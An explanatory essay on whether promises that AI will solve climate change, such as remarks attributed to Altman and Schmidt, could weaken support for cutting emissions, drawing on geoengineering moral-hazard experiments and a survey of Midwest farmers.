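Climate researchers have long worried that the prospect of geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, would weaken support for cutting emissions. People might see less need for cuts if they expected technology to solve the problem. The promise that AI will fix the climate could weaken support in the same way.

The evidence on how people respond to hearing about geoengineering is mixed. In a 2016 experiment with more than 650 people in Germany, Christine Merk and colleagues told some participants about geoengineering by reflecting sunlight, then let everyone pay to offset emissions. Those who had heard about it paid for more offsets, apparently because the idea alarmed them. But in a 2019 American experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues, people who read that geoengineering was a major solution worried less about climate change, which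 lowered their support for cutting emissions. Altman's phrase "fixing the climate" is closer to the message in the American experiment because it describes a solution and mentions nothing frightening.

No well-known study tests whether promises about AI make people worry less about climate change. Maaz Gardezi and J. Gordon Arbuckle came fairly close with a survey of nearly 5,000 grain farmers in the American Midwest. They found that farmers with more faith in technology were less supportive of adapting to climate change and more inclined to put it off, but the survey can't show that this faith caused their reluctance. Researchers could test this by showing people Altman's promise, Schmidt's remark or neither, then asking about both a carbon tax and limits on AI, since the promise might weaken support for both.

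Schmidt's version may be the most harmful, because it combines the promise that AI will solve climate change with the claim that present efforts will fail. Joshi calls the second part "tactical fatalism". Schmidt's version resembles the doomism that Michael Mann criticizes, but it also gives people a reason to feel good about giving up.

Companies may be more tempted than the public to relax. Joshi finds that most major technology companies are drifting away from their own climate targets, while their sustainability reports prominently feature what AI could do for the climate. Growing demand for computing would explain the missed targets even without such promises, but the promises make them easier to excuse. A news summary on illuminem warned that AI's climate promise could remain an "overhyped offset". Nobody can verify a discovery that AI has not yet made, whereas a buyer of ordinary carbon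 offsets can have someone check that the trees exist.
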